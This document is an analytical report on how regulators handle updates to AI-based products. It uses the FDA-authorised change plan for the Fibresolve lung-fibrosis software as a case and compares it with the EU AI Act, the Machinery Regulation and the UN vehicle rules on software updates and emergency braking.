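### Fibresolve: an authorised device updated under its plan

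Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Some of the paper's authors work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two results. If any of this information is missing, the software uses version 1 instead. The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients, and the protocol allowed a loss of 10 percentage points on either measure.

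| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed on both measures. The versions disagreed on ten patients and, judging by the totals, version 2 corrected eight errors and introduced two. These numbers are too small to establish an improvement, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge, but they are good evidence against a large loss of performance.

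The 10-point tolerance is generous. At the limit, a new version would identify only 31% of patients with the disease, about a quarter fewer than version 1. The team based the tolerance on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which is a weak basis because a smaller original study would have had a wider interval and so justified a larger loss. The harm to patients from a missed diagnosis would be a better basis. The choice of tolerance made no difference here, since version 2 would also have passed with a tolerance of 2 points.

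Results from the same 300 patients had supported the original authorisation. None of the patients were in the training data, but the team already knew how version 1 had performed on them. In its guidance, FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data. Reusing the data once may do little harm, but a manufacturer that tests version after version on these patients would need new data or a statistical correction.

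The update also did not fix a known weakness. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions identified only 11.8% of those with the disease. A non-inferiority test cannot reveal a weakness that both versions share, because the new version is no worse than the old one.

### Few manufacturers use change plans

Only 28 (16.7%) of the 168 machine learning-enabled medical devices that FDA authorised in 2024 had a change plan, according to a review of their public summaries (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). For 2025, the consultancy Innolitics counts 30 with change plans among 295 cleared devices (10%) in its *2025 Year in Review*. The two counts may use different methods, so they do not establish that use of change plans is falling.

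A research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, covering 2023 to 2025, also found that most manufacturers do not use the plans. The letter calls this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. That may be true, but some manufacturers may have no updates planned.

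Outsiders can rarely judge the trade-offs in these devices. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 summaries (29.2%) reported both sensitivity and specificity. Without both figures, a reader cannot tell whether a more sensitive device also raises more false alarms.

The rules may develop further. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document to help other countries adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among FDA's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

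### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its main duties on high-risk AI systems, which include some safety components of regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and accuracy. A substantial modification means a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market is substantial if

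- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and
- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also cover the changes' effect on performance and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The provider has to settle these changes by the first conformity assessment, whereas a manufacturer can ask FDA to authorise a plan for a device already on sale.

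The Act is less clear about a model that the provider retrains in-house and then releases as an update. Such a model does not keep learning in use, so the special rule does not obviously cover it. The general definition of substantial modification should still help, because it excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. A cautious provider would therefore describe the retraining, tests and limits in the original documentation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published by the Brussels think tank CERRE in June 2026, reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

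Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This can include a hospital or factory that retrains a system it has bought.

The Act does not prescribe a method for making trade-offs, but Annex IV requires providers to document their decisions about any trade-off in the technical solutions they chose to meet the Act's requirements. Article 9 requires an "appropriate balance" between measures and testing against predefined metrics and thresholds. Neither provision specifies how many fewer false alarms would justify one more missed detection.

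These duties do not apply yet. Technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late, so the EU postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act. They will apply to systems in listed areas such as employment and critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*.

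The Act has little direct effect on emergency braking in cars. Road vehicles belong to Section B of its Annex I, and only a few articles apply to products in that section, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The detailed requirements for cars come from vehicle law.

### Self-evolving behaviour in machinery

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to examine certain safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) explain that this requirement covers only systems that keep learning after sale, not models whose training ended before release.

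Whether a system counts as self-evolving depends on where the learning takes place, not on how often the model's behaviour changes. For example, if a camera system stops a circular saw when a hand comes too close, and its model learns while the saw is in use, a notified body has to assess it. If the manufacturer freezes the model before sale, the system is not self-evolving, even with a new model every month.

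A fixed model may still need outside assessment. The regulation puts devices that detect people on a second list, and their manufacturers can avoid using a notified body only if a suitable harmonised standard exists. Wolny and colleagues point out that the same detector could therefore be high-risk under the AI Act before a standard appears but not afterwards, because the Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if it needs third-party assessment. They wrote before the 2026 amendment, so a machine manufacturer should check this link against the amended Act.

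The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of substantial modification, which includes digital changes. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to ensure the machine's stability or strength.

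Suppose a factory owner raises the saw detector's decision threshold to reduce needless stops, and the detector then misses more hands. This increases an existing risk, but if it calls for no new protective measures, it is not a substantial modification. The definition could miss changes that reduce needless stops at the expense of detecting hands. The regulation does require safety software to keep a five-year log of versions installed after sale, which would at least help an investigator find out when a manufacturer's update changed the detector.

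### Rules and standards for road vehicles

In countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations, an approval authority tests a type of car before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 156 covers later software updates. The manufacturer needs a certified process for managing them and must record whether each update affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which decides whether the change needs further tests.

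UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, requires the car to brake for a pedestrian target in track tests and the manufacturer to design the system to avoid braking when no collision is imminent. It does not specify how to balance missed pedestrians against unnecessary braking. The tests cover a limited set of situations, so a retrained detector could pass them all and still miss more adults at night than before.

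Regulators are turning to safety cases for self-driving cars. In an interview in Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), Li Jun, an engineering professor at Tsinghua University, said the UN's vehicle forum (WP.29), US federal rules and China's mandatory standards are converging on this approach. Manufacturers would have to explain why the car is safe within its operating conditions, what data and assumptions the argument depends on, and what risk remains. A UN regulation binds only the countries that apply it, so a manufacturer has to check whether the rules on automated driving are in force in each market.

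China plans to introduce its safety requirements for automated driving in July 2027. According to Li, manufacturers will have to run a safety management system after deployment and submit monitoring reports. These duties would help reveal a harmful update, but Li did not say which updates would need approval before release.

Two standards offer more detailed help with the safety case, although neither is a law. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and describes properties of an AI system that can support a safety argument. UL 4600, the source of the safety performance indicators described earlier, helps assessors check that a safety case for an autonomous product is complete and well formed. Wolny and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can use the two together and include evidence from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They warn that following such guidance does not guarantee a strong enough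 argument, or one that a notified body will accept.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers reassessment | Main evidence | Conflicting safety goals | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | A significant change outside the plan, or a failure to follow the protocol | Tests against criteria set in advance | Manufacturer explains how it will prevent unacceptable loss; no method | Tracking of performance and adverse events |
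| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Conformity assessment and technical documentation | Provider records trade-offs and seeks a balance; no method | Monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | An unplanned change that increases risk and calls for certain new protective measures | Risk assessment, with a notified body in some cases | No method | Five-year log of software versions |
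| UN Regulations 152 and 156 | An update that affects an approved system | Track tests and a certified update process | Both braking errors covered; no method | Record of each update |
| China's planned requirements | Not given in Li's account | Safety case | Not given in Li's account | Monitoring reports after deployment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | A change that undermines the safety case | Safety case | Manufacturer has to argue for its choice | Safety performance indicators in UL 4600 |

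A manufacturer that sells in several markets can use one trade-off record, like the one for the higher braking threshold, for all of them. The record could supply the acceptance criteria for an FDA plan, the account of trade-offs for the AI Act and part of the safety case for a vehicle. The manufacturer still has to determine separately for each market whether the law requires approval for a change.

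### Approving a process or reviewing each change

The main argument for approving changes in advance is speed. Almarie and colleagues found a median review time of 151 days for devices that resembled an existing product and 372 days for new types. A manufacturer that retrained its model every three months would usually have the next version ready before FDA had ruled on the last. Meanwhile, patients would keep depending on a model with known faults. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper by surgeons, warns of regulatory bottlenecks that delay improvements. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that traditional validation is inadequate for AI because it assumes that a system stays the same throughout its life.

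A less obvious advantage of a plan is that the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria before anyone has seen the results. If it applied after testing, it could choose criteria that suit its new model.

The argument for reviewing each change is that a reviewer may notice a problem nobody thought to test for. The input filter in the SMIRK demonstrator met its overall limit on missed pedestrians even though it rejected many images of a construction worker. Under a plan with the same limit, the team could have released the filter without showing the results to anyone outside the team. A regulator who saw the results for each slice of the data might have stopped the release. However, review is not reliable either, since the developers published those results without commenting on the problem.

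A poorly chosen tolerance is also harder to correct once it is part of an authorised plan, because FDA does not intend to re-examine changes made under the plan when the manufacturer later applies for something else. A tolerance that is too loose could therefore apply to every planned update until monitoring reveals harm, and missed detections are often hard to find in monitoring data.

Approval in advance best suits repeated changes of a familiar kind, such as retraining on more data from the same sensors. The plan should set a tolerance for each important slice, limit the total loss over all updates and require fresh test data. Individual review is better when the manufacturer wants to add a new sensor or group of users, or to trade one kind of error for another beyond what the plan allows. For updates between these extremes, a regulator could approve the process but require the manufacturer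 to submit the results for every slice before or soon after release. This would take less time than a full review and give someone outside the company a chance to notice what the plan left out.
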